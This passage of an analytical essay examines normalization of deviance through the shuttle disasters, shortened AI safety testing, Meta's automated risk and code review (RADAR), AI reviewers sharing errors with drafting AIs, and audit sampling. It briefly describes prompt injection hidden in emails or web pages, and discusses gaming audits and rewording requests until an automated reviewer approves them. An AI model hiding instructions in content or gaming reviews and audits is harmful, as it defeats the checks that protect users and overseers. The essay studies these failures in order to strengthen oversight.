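Suppose each flight independently has the same chance p of disaster. The chance that n flights in a row are safe is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening, and statisticians treat it as the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the run. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than a few dozen flights, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

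| Trials in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 24 (shuttle flights before Challenger's last) | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 87 (shuttle flights between the two accidents) | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were compatible with a risk of nearly 12% per flight, though they don't show that the risk was that high. The shuttle had two disasters in its first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, 24 flights in a row would all be safe about 65% of the time.

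Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, 24 safe flights in a row had a 79% chance, and if the managers were right, nearly 100%. The safe record was almost no help in deciding between estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

The same arithmetic applies to the officer who has approved 30 search assistants without incident. Up to 9.5% of such assistants could still cause an incident. If the agency would tolerate incidents from only 1 in every 1,000 assistants, it would need about 3,000 without an incident before the record alone could support a rate that low.

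Even this bound is too optimistic if conditions change. NASA had 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster, but the joints had never been colder than 53°F at launch. They were at 31°F when Challenger launched.

Counting only disasters also discards useful evidence. The Rogers Commission found that gas or heat had damaged the rings in the joints between booster segments on seven of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. Reviewers would have learned much more by recording those seven flights as warnings than by recording all 24 as successes. An agency can collect similar evidence by tracking cases where an AI assistant retrieved a private document but the employee didn't open it.

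### Telling justified relaxation from drift

A long safe record can still be a good reason to relax a rule. Three questions help separate a justified change from drift: Did the organization write down in advance what evidence would justify the change? Could that evidence have revealed harm? Can the organization restore the old rule if things go wrong?

| Question | O-ring erosion | Foam strikes |
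|---|---|---|
| Criterion written in advance? | No, the erosion limit came after the damage | No, "in-family" replaced a rule against dangerous debris |
| Could the evidence have revealed harm? | Partly, inspectors examined recovered boosters, but managers overlooked the effect of cold | Partly, NASA missed two of the earlier ramp losses and never tested a foam strike on the wing's edge |
| Could NASA return to the old rule? | On paper, but it kept waiving the launch constraint | On paper, but it kept postponing the deadline |

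The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so they saw no pattern. Adding the undamaged flights reveals a pattern. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Still, the managers could hardly have seen the danger in a chart that left out the undamaged flights.

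The agency could instead plan the relaxation. Suppose it announces that it will stop checking the data section of requests for search assistants if 300 assistants run for six months without exposing personal information. Each month, auditors ask every assistant for private records they planted on its drive. If one assistant reveals a planted record, the check returns for all of them. If all 300 pass, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of similar assistants would fail the same test. If it relied on employees' complaints instead, six months without a complaint might only mean that nobody had reported a leak.

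An agency could still write a bad criterion in advance, such as "no complaints for a month". New evidence also sometimes justifies a change that nobody planned. Thiokol's laboratory test was real evidence about how much damage a ring could survive, but engineers misused it by setting a limit and then finding an explanation when a ring exceeded it. A change made without an advance criterion needs a check by someone who didn't take part in the earlier approvals.

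### A term that has spread

People now use "normalization of deviance" for almost any bad habit at work. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as a process in which departures from norms, in NASA's case safety protocols, become ingrained in an organization. Readers could easily take this to mean that NASA had got used to breaking its safety rules, which is close to the hypothesis Vaughan rejected. Vaughan's *System Effects* also stretches the idea by suggesting that a similar process occurred in sports doping and at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, though many of the people involved knew they were cheating.

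Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word "safety" has expanded in a similar way, to cover milder problems and entirely different ones. This kind of expansion makes lapses harder to correct. An organization can discipline a manager who knowingly cuts corners, but disciplining one person will change little if a whole team has sincerely redefined the danger. The team then needs outsiders who still compare its decisions with the original standard.

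Normalization of deviance, in the strict sense, requires an existing standard, a departure from it that people notice, a sincere judgment that the departure is acceptable, and later decisions that treat the new level as normal. Without evidence of those steps, "cutting corners" or "taking a risk" is usually a better description.

### AI agents and shorter safety tests

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI models take consequential actions even though the models don't reliably follow instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies reduce human oversight and, in Rehberger's words, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the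 presence of robust security".

The criticism of that inference is sound, and the statistics strengthen it. If an assistant has handled 3,000 emails and none contained an attack, its record includes no trials of how it responds to attacks. Attackers can also wait until an assistant has access to something valuable, so the failure rate may jump when the record looks best.

Whether letting an AI assistant send emails without human approval counts as normalization of deviance depends on the company's earlier rules. A company would fit the strict definition if it required approval for every email, saw the assistant make mistakes, judged them tolerable and then dropped the requirement. A company that never required approval took a risk from the start but had no standard to relax. Meta's relaxed threshold for automatic code approval also raises the question of what evidence justified the change.

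In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. The report relied on eight people, who said such tests normally took several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

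OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is plausible, since software can get through a set of questions in hours that would take people weeks. But automated tests mostly look for problems somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find new ones. The reports compare how long the tests took, not how many dangers they caught, so they can't show how much protection, if any, was lost.

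On this evidence, ordinary commercial pressure describes the shorter tests better than normalization does. The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors, and at least one tester saw the shorter tests as a mistake. That objection doesn't rule out normalization, since Thiokol's engineers objected too. But the reports don't show that OpenAI had set a minimum testing period or cited earlier safe releases as the reason for cutting the time. Commercial pressure could still turn into normalization if later teams treated a few days of testing as standard and measured the next cut against that.

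The evidence from 2026 on whether OpenAI loosened its risk review is mixed. In August, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Also in August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were guiding the speed of its work, following Astra's cybersecurity test results and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Moon's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026). It also scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, according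 to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

A company that cancels a release and openly admits the danger is heeding some warnings, but it may still ignore others. NASA stopped flights over a cracked fuel duct while it continued to fly with eroding O-rings. Drift at OpenAI would be more likely to show up in routine releases, where the warning signs are weaker. To find it, an outsider would need to know how long the company tested each successive model and what reason it recorded whenever it shortened the tests.

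## When software does the reviewing

Some organizations that receive more requests than their staff can read have handed part of the review to software. Software doesn't become less careful after many approvals or skip pages to meet a quota, but it can apply a bad standard as consistently as a good one. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated reviews of the risks of new products and features, and reviews of changes to its code. It has published detailed results only for the code reviews.

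### Meta's product risk review

For years, product teams at Meta needed approval from human reviewers before releasing a feature to billions of users. The reviewers considered whether the feature might violate people's privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements.

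Human review is no longer the default, though people still review some projects, for instance if the risks are new or the team wants more feedback. The product team itself describes the project, decides whether to ask for human review and confirms that the safeguards are in place.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human experts on "novel and complex issues". Yet the documents showed it was considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, since a change in a sensitive area can be trivial, such as moving a button in a teenager's settings menu. But the system relies on product teams' answers to tell trivial changes from serious ones, and Meta evaluates those teams partly on how quickly they launch products.

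Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted some automation but objected to taking it too far. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automated flagging could reduce duplicated work if people oversaw the system. Meta said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no human has assessed. It also left decisions about products and data in the European Union with its Irish headquarters.

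In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that technology could now handle many routine decisions, so some areas needed fewer people. The memo didn't say how many jobs were cut (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* reports that most of those who lost their jobs had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would now review low-risk updates, and people would audit its decisions later. People would still review updates with high or novel risks.

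The cuts weaken the argument that a fast lane frees reviewers' time for risky requests. In the earlier example, reviewers had two hours for each of 50 requests. If software takes 40 of them, the other ten can get ten hours each. If the organization then cuts half of its reviewers' hours, each request gets five. If it cuts 80%, each gets two, the same as before the software took over. Someone also needs time to audit the software. The reports on Meta don't give the size of the risk team before the cuts, so it isn't clear where in this range the company falls.

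Meta has a stronger reason than most companies to keep its review working. It is under a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, and paid a related $5 billion fine. Part of the risk team's job is to catch product changes that could violate the order.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) puts the number of reviews at tens of thousands a year. AI fills in much of the paperwork in advance, identifies applicable legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working on them. In most cases it also does the first pass of the review, while experts check its work and concentrate on difficult cases.

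The early scanning could improve review. An engineer who gets a warning in the first week can still change the design, whereas reviewers who see a project only at final sign-off can do little except delay it. But Protti promises "dramatically better outcomes" without giving any figures for missed risks or overturned decisions. It is also unclear whether experts double-check every first pass or only a sample, and whether they do so before launch. Checks after launch can limit how long a feature does harm but cannot prevent its release.

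### How RADAR approves a code change

Meta's system for reviewing code is called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). A "diff" is a proposed change to the code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain why the company built the system in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the changes that people added to the shared codebase roughly doubled in length. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code. Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

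A change must pass every stage that applies to it, or it goes to a human reviewer.

| Stage | Changes written by AI tools | Changes written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Meta must have approved the tool, and some tools need a clean record | The author needs a suitable role and a team on call for problems |
| Static checks | No open-source code and no code subject to financial-reporting rules | The same, plus lists of barred files and phrases |
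| Risk score | Among the safest 20% by default, or 50% for trusted tasks | Among the safest 5% by default |
| Language-model review | Every edit is of a safe type, with confidence of at least 8 out of 10 | The same type of review |
| After approval | Lands after a delay in which a person can still reject it | The author can land it at once, and a person reviews it later or not at all |

The eligibility rules are strictest for an AI tool called RACER, which carries out preset tasks such as deleting unused code. Each kind of task must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident (a fault serious enough to disrupt Meta's services). It must also have had few changes rejected by human reviewers or later undone by engineers. RADAR caps how many changes a task can land each day, from 10 to 2,000 depending on the task.

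A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more changes. A task that landed 10 changes a day without an incident would have 600 after 60 days, and by the 3/n rule from the shuttle example, its incident rate could still be as high as 0.5%. At 2,000 changes a day, the limit would be 0.0025%. Either limit might no longer hold if Meta changed the AI model that writes the code.

The static checks use simple facts about a change, such as which files it touches. The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Neither shows what the code does, so a language model then reads it. The language model looks for safe kinds of edit, such as new tests or better documentation, and for warning signs, such as a logic error or an exposed password. If it finds even one warning sign, the change goes to a person.

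Adams and colleagues also include "deterministic validation", meaning checks that give the same result every time, but they don't list all the checks. For changes written by people, the automated tests must be in an acceptable state.

Meta can approve a tool once and let its changes land without a risk score or an AI review if the tool makes fully specified edits without a language model, such as renaming a function everywhere. One part of the company has also loosened the risk-score threshold for automated changes so far that it effectively doesn't apply, so those changes depend mainly on the language model's judgment.

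### What RADAR's safety figures can't show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or about 62%. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. During the rollout, Meta relaxed the main risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making production less safe.

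The figures suggest that RADAR isn't letting through a lot of broken code, but they don't show that its review is as good as a person's, because Meta selected the changes for low risk. To illustrate the risk score, Adams and colleagues describe flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so a flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviewed them. RADAR's usual thresholds are much stricter, so selection alone could explain most of the gap.

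Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. If it had sent a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers, the two halves would have been equally risky on average, and any difference in incidents would have been evidence about the reviewers.

The rates are also hard to interpret because they cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that didn't land through it. If those were never released, they couldn't have caused harm, and counting only the changes that landed would raise the revert rate from a third to just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate from one fiftieth to about one thirtieth. More likely, people reviewed and landed many of the 38%, in which case the figures partly reflect human review.

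The evidence for relaxing the threshold is weaker still. Adams and colleagues give the same two rates for all 535,290 changes together, not separately for those before and after the threshold was relaxed. Suppose four fifths of the changes came before and caused incidents at one hundredth of the usual rate. The last fifth could then have caused incidents at six times the earlier changes' rate, and the overall figure would still be one fiftieth of the usual rate. Adams and colleagues also don't report a criterion, set in advance, for when relaxing the threshold would be justified, which is part of the previous section's test for drift. Meta can reverse course, though, by pausing automation for any use that causes an incident.

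The most direct evidence on whether human reviewers would have done better is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident caused by a RADAR-reviewed change and seem to have judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is awkward. That is encouraging, but the experts worked for Meta and had to guess what a colleague would have noticed.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or 3.3 times as long, which would be about 70%. The reported 35% cut in the time spent waiting for and undergoing review is at least possible. Both comparisons also have the selection problem, because easy changes would probably get through human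 review faster than hard ones.

### GreenLight and other automated approvers

PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, now has a version of RADAR called GreenLight. It lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests (proposed code changes) from PyTorch's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GreenLight extends the method to open-source code, all of which Meta's RADAR sends to human reviewers.

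The plan PyTorch (2026) set out in May limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. PyTorch said it intended to remove the wait for changes that were already easy to review, without relaxing its standard for accepting code. It also said that it didn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository and that people who use AI in place of typing should read every line. That norm matters more with an AI reviewer, because if a maintainer skims code that an AI agent wrote and GreenLight approves it, nobody has properly read it.

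Similar products have appeared quickly. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub's Copilot, which could already review pull requests, could now approve them. Razzaq (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* that Anthropic launched Claude Ship in November, with three agents that review, fix and approve pull requests.

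Some companies already approve many code changes without human review. At the customer-service software company Intercom, AI agents drive more than 93% of pull requests in the two main codebases, and more than 19% are approved with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. The web-hosting company Vercel reports a higher share in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. These percentages don't measure how many faults get through.

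The human review that software replaces was not always thorough. Vercel says 18% were "rubber-stamped in under 5 minutes" under its old process. A few minutes may be enough for a one-line fix, but a company that wants to know what it loses by automating should compare the software with what its reviewers did, not with what its policy required.

### Why code is the easier case

Meta's two systems both fast-track approval, but they differ in the information available to the software and how soon anyone learns of its mistakes.

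| | Product risk review | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| What the software reviews | A team's answers, plus proposals and code | The code change itself |
| Typical sign of a mistake | A complaint, an investigation, a harmed user | A failed test, a crash, a revert |
| Time until the sign appears | Often months | Often minutes or hours |
| Ability to undo the harm | Often partial or none | Usually good |
| Published results | Volume only | Relative revert and incident rates |

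Suppose an engineer's change breaks the document-search assistant. Employees notice within minutes, and the engineer restores the old version. At Intercom, code goes live an average of 12 minutes after someone merges it into the codebase. The company argues that small, frequent releases make faults easier to find and reverse.

Now suppose the change adds the personnel folders to the index. The assistant works and passes every test, but months later an employee comes across a colleague's medical-leave letter. The engineer can remove the folders from the index, but that doesn't undo the disclosure.

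Harm from a social-media feature can be even harder to trace. If Meta changed how it recommends accounts to teenagers, and some of them became more anxious over the next year, it would be hard to separate the effect of that change from those of school, friends and hundreds of other updates. Adams and colleagues note that even for a production incident, Meta sometimes struggles to identify which change was responsible when several were made close together.

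Fast feedback also improves the reviewer. Meta can use each incident and revert to check its risk score and bar tasks that cause trouble. A system that reviews product risks rarely gets such clear results to learn from. If a harmful feature never prompts a complaint, the company may count the approval as a success.

The line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. A security hole in code can go unnoticed for years, and Adams and colleagues say that their measures don't directly capture long-term maintainability. But some product risks are quick to check. Software can reliably check whether a sign-up page links to the privacy policy, and the team can add a missing link the same day. Automating that part of product review seems sensible.

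Deciding whether to build something at all is harder to automate. Vercel says AI handles "verification" (checking that a change works) well, but separates this from "alignment" (agreeing on what to build and how). *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes what happens without alignment. Apache DataFusion, an open-source project that Lamb helps maintain, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has.

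Product risk reviewers mostly have to decide whether a feature that works exactly as designed should exist, for whom, and with what limits. So even if RADAR's code results are as good as they look, they provide little evidence about whether Meta can safely automate product review.

### AI-written answers and AI reviewers

At Meta, AI now fills in part of the documentation and does the first pass of most reviews. Smaller organizations can end up with the same arrangement without planning it. A Maryland agency could follow the state's tip and have Gemini draft its request, and the office that receives the request could use a language model to summarize it.

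AI can make the form more accurate if it checks the relevant code and files. A product manager may not remember which personal data a feature uses, but software can search the code and list it. If the AI that fills in the form for the document-search assistant can scan the shared drive, it could find the medical-leave letters that the team didn't know about. Few human officers would have time to open every file. The agency would first have to decide whether to let the AI read private records for this purpose.

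If the AI filling in the form sees only the team's description, though, it may turn "working papers" into a confident "no personal data". The AI reviewer then gets a clear, consistent and false answer. A better reviewing model wouldn't help, because nothing in the file points to the letters. A person who didn't know the answer might have left the box empty or written "I think so", and either would have given the reviewer a reason to ask.

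Drafting the answers with AI also means the form no longer makes the team think about whom the system could harm. An official who skims a finished list is less likely to notice that a group is missing.

Instant decisions also make it easier to keep rewording a request until it passes, because an AI assistant can rewrite the answers in seconds. After ten attempts, a request may pass only because its wording suits the reviewing software. A record of earlier attempts would let a human auditor see what changed between them.

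An AI reviewer can also miss a problem because it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the answers. Suppose 1,000 requests contain a serious risk, and the drafting AI leaves it out of 100 of them. If the reviewing AI detects 90% of serious risks, 10 of those omissions get through, assuming the risks the drafting AI missed are no harder to detect than the others. If the two models have similar training and the reviewing AI misses half of what the drafting AI missed, 50 get through, and if both miss exactly the same risks, all 100 do.

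There is little direct evidence on how much these errors overlap in risk review. RADAR's language model approves changes that another AI tool wrote, but Adams and colleagues don't report whether both use the same underlying model or whether the reviewer misses more faults in AI-written code than in human-written code. Comparing the two kinds of code would be especially useful, since Meta has plenty of both.

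*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) compared models' choices of scientific projects with those of human researchers, and its results give some hints about automated review. On average, two models gave the same kind of result in 61.9% of cases, and both departed from the human choice in 15.6%. Two independent models would both depart that often if each did so about 40% of the time. If the individual rates are lower, the models share more errors than chance would produce.

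*rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to read a recent paper, propose five small experiments and choose one. It found no evidence that the agents' choices were better than the first experiments they had written. Asking a model to check its own work may therefore help less than it seems to.

*Taste-Bench*, the test introduced in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), comes closer to a reviewer's job, which is mostly to catch errors the author hasn't noticed. In its hardest group of questions, a model has to recognize an agent's mistake in an engineering task before the agent did. Fourteen models averaged 35.9% on these questions, compared with 58.1% on engineering questions that involved comparing parallel approaches.

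Using a model from a different developer might reduce the overlap, although models trained on similar text can still miss the same things. Giving the reviewer different evidence seems more reliable. A second model that reads the list of files on the drive can catch an omission it would miss if it read only the same form.

### How well language models judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well language models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. No quick test can show which proposal is better, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard.

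An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers were strongly confident in and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

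With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. The test is still good evidence that models did worse than people on this task, but it doesn't reliably show which model is best.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it chose correctly in about 51 of the 74 and in only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. An AI risk reviewer with the same tendency might rate a file highly for answering every item on the form and overlook a weak safeguard.

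The human results also show that people are not a perfect standard. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they talked to each other. Discussion and the filter for confidence raised it to 68%, and selecting pairs with a clear gap in scores helped raise it to 77%. In some cases, one person had misread a proposal. A short conversation between two reviewers can therefore improve their judgment considerably, but an instant decision leaves no time for one.

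The comparison may also be unfair to both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the models or the people had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Choosing a promising research project also differs from deciding whether a product is safe. A risk reviewer can often consult laws, company rules and past incidents, which makes parts of the job easier for a model. But weighing a small chance of serious harm against a modest benefit takes the kind of judgment that TASTE tests.

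Skill at other tasks doesn't seem to carry over reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. So a company that puts a newer model into its review system can't assume the model will judge risks better just because it writes better code.

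## Measuring whether review still catches problems

The easiest figures to collect about an approval process are turnaround time, the share of reviews completed and the share of requests approved, but none of them can show whether reviewers, human or software, still catch problems. In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose the share of risky uses that the intake form catches falls from 90% to 70%. Suppose also that fast-lane approval takes one day, full review takes 20 days, and full reviewers refuse a third of the risky uses they receive.

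| | Form catches 90% | Form catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average turnaround | 3.7 days | 3.5 days |
| Reviews completed | 100% | 100% |
| Requests approved | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Risky uses in the fast lane | 5 | 15 |

A manager who saw only the first three rows would think the service had improved slightly.

The organization can't learn how many fast-lane uses are risky by studying the full-review files more closely. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any process in which a filter decides which items people examine, such as a search that picks documents for lawyers to read. The 860 fast-lane uses could all be harmless or all be risky. The 140 files in full review would be the same in either case, so any calculation based on them would give the same answer. Without further assumptions, the organization can't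 rule out the worse case until it opens some fast-lane files.

### Random full review of fast-lane approvals

An organization can audit its fast lane by selecting approved uses at random and giving each one the full review it skipped. It can then use the results to estimate how many risky uses got through. The study that found one in six IRB exemptions wrong used a similar method, comparing approved studies with the federal rules.

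If 5 of the 860 fast-lane uses are risky, an organization must audit a random sample of 387 files, or 45% of its fast lane, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The chance of missing all five is the number of possible samples without a risky use divided by the number of all possible samples of that size, and 387 files is the smallest sample that brings it below 5%.

The sample barely grows with volume, as long as the share of risky uses stays the same.

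| Requests | Fast lane | Risky uses in it | Files to audit | Increase in full-review workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 860 | 5 | 387 | 276% |
| 10,000 | 8,600 | 50 | 499 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 86,000 | 500 | 513 | 4% |

A random audit of 514 files is enough, however many uses an organization fast-tracks. The audit would nearly quadruple the full-review workload of the smallest organization in the table but add very little to that of the largest. Companies that fast-track tens of thousands of uses a year therefore can't cite volume as a reason not to audit them.

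The required sample size depends on the number of fast-lane uses divided by the number of risky ones among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid audit can do fundamentally better than this, even if it chooses each file based on the previous ones. So if an excellent intake form let only 5 risky uses into a fast lane of 8,600, the audit would need about 3,900 files to have the same chance of finding one. But if one in six fast-lane uses were misrated, as in the IRB sample, 17 files would usually be enough. An organization that has never audited its fast lane can therefore learn something useful in a week.

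Finding one risky use is a modest goal, and the audit gives only a rough estimate of the total. If the sample of 387 contains two risky uses, the best estimate for the whole fast lane is about four, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 11. The audit also removes few of the risky uses. If 50 of 8,600 uses are risky, a sample of 499 contains about three of them. The other 47 stay in use unless the organization works out what the three have in common and searches for similar ones.

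An audit that finds no risky uses can be falsely reassuring. Suppose auditors check 131 of the 860 fast-lane uses and find no risky ones. The organization can then be 95% confident that at most 17, or 2%, are risky. But the form sent only 45 risky uses to full review, so if the fast lane contains another 17, the form caught just 73% of the total. If auditors check only 50 uses and find no risky ones, the fast lane could still contain 48, which would mean that the form missed more risky uses than it caught.

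These calculations assume that auditors recognize every risky use they examine. If they recognize only 80%, they need to examine 484 files instead of 387. They would need far more if they read only the form, because the medical-leave letters don't appear on it. The organization must also decide what counts as risky before it sees the results. If it then rewrites the form to catch the cases the audit found, it needs a new sample to test the new form, because the old sample would make the form look better than it is.

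A team that knows which approvals the auditors will check can handle those carefully and neglect the rest. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports a figure in 12 rounds, of which an auditor checks four. When the company knew which four, it reported honestly in them and overstated the figure by five percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor never saw a discrepancy. When the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret, it always caught a company that overstated the figure in every round, usually within the first few rounds.

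The simulated company could also use a small sample to hide an overstatement. When it based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the margin of error grew from about 3 points to about 10, so a 5-point overstatement fell within it. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught this at the first check, though it would also have flagged an honest company with few cases. In another version, the company calculated its figure in five defensible ways and reported the most flattering, which improved the figure by about 4.5 points on average. Burnat and Davidson invented the numbers to test audit rules, so the simulation doesn't show how often real companies use these methods. But a manager embarrassed by an audit could do something similar by cutting next year's sample to 50 or narrowing the definition of "risky".

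### Sampling suspicious requests more heavily

A small organization can audit far fewer files by checking the most suspicious uses at a higher rate. Suppose 100 of the 860 fast-lane uses show a warning sign, such as a team that reworded its answers several times, and that these 100 include four of the five risky uses. If auditors check 50 of the 100 and 76 of the other 760, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one risky use. That takes 126 files, about a third of the 387 that a simple random sample would take for the same chance.

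The auditors can't scale up their findings directly, because they deliberately sampled more heavily where problems were likely. On average they would find 2.1 risky uses among the 126 files. Applying that rate to all 860 gives an estimate of 14, nearly three times the true number of 5. They can correct this by weighting each sampled file by the size of its group divided by the number sampled from that group. Each suspicious file then counts as 2 (100/50) and each of the others as 10 (760/76), so the average estimate is 2 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 5. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses the same rule to correct automated labels on research papers.

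*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) applies the method on a larger scale, to passages from company filings that a language model classified. People checked 45% of the passages on which the model's votes were borderline, compared with 3% of the whole pool. The researchers recorded each passage's chance of selection so that they could correct for the imbalance later.

The weights correct the estimate even if the warning signs are useless, but the method then no longer reduces the number of files auditors need to review. If all five risky uses were among the 760 ordinary ones, the 126 files would have only a 41% chance of including one, compared with 55% for a simple random sample of the same size. The estimate would also be unstable, since each risky use found in the ordinary group adds ten to the total. Auditors should still never skip the ordinary group, because a risky use with no warning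 signs is the kind the organization doesn't yet know how to look for. The document-search assistant could easily be one.

### Seeded test cases and airport baggage screening

A random audit measures how many risky uses got through, but when problems are rare it provides little evidence about any one reviewer. Seeded test cases, which are requests the organization plants among the real ones, measure a reviewer's performance more directly because the organization already knows the right answers. For example, it might submit a request for a search assistant in which the form mentions only working papers but the attached folder list includes a folder called "Leave requests". A reviewer's hit rate is the share of these flawed requests that they stop. If the organization also plants sound requests and counts how many the reviewer wrongly stops, it can calculate d', a measure of how well the reviewer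 tells flawed requests from sound ones.

Airports have for years used seeded tests called threat image projection. The system inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of roughly 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the object was a test. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training.

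The best evidence on what these scores mean comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. The scores do reflect the ability to find real items, since the odds of success in a covert test rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score.

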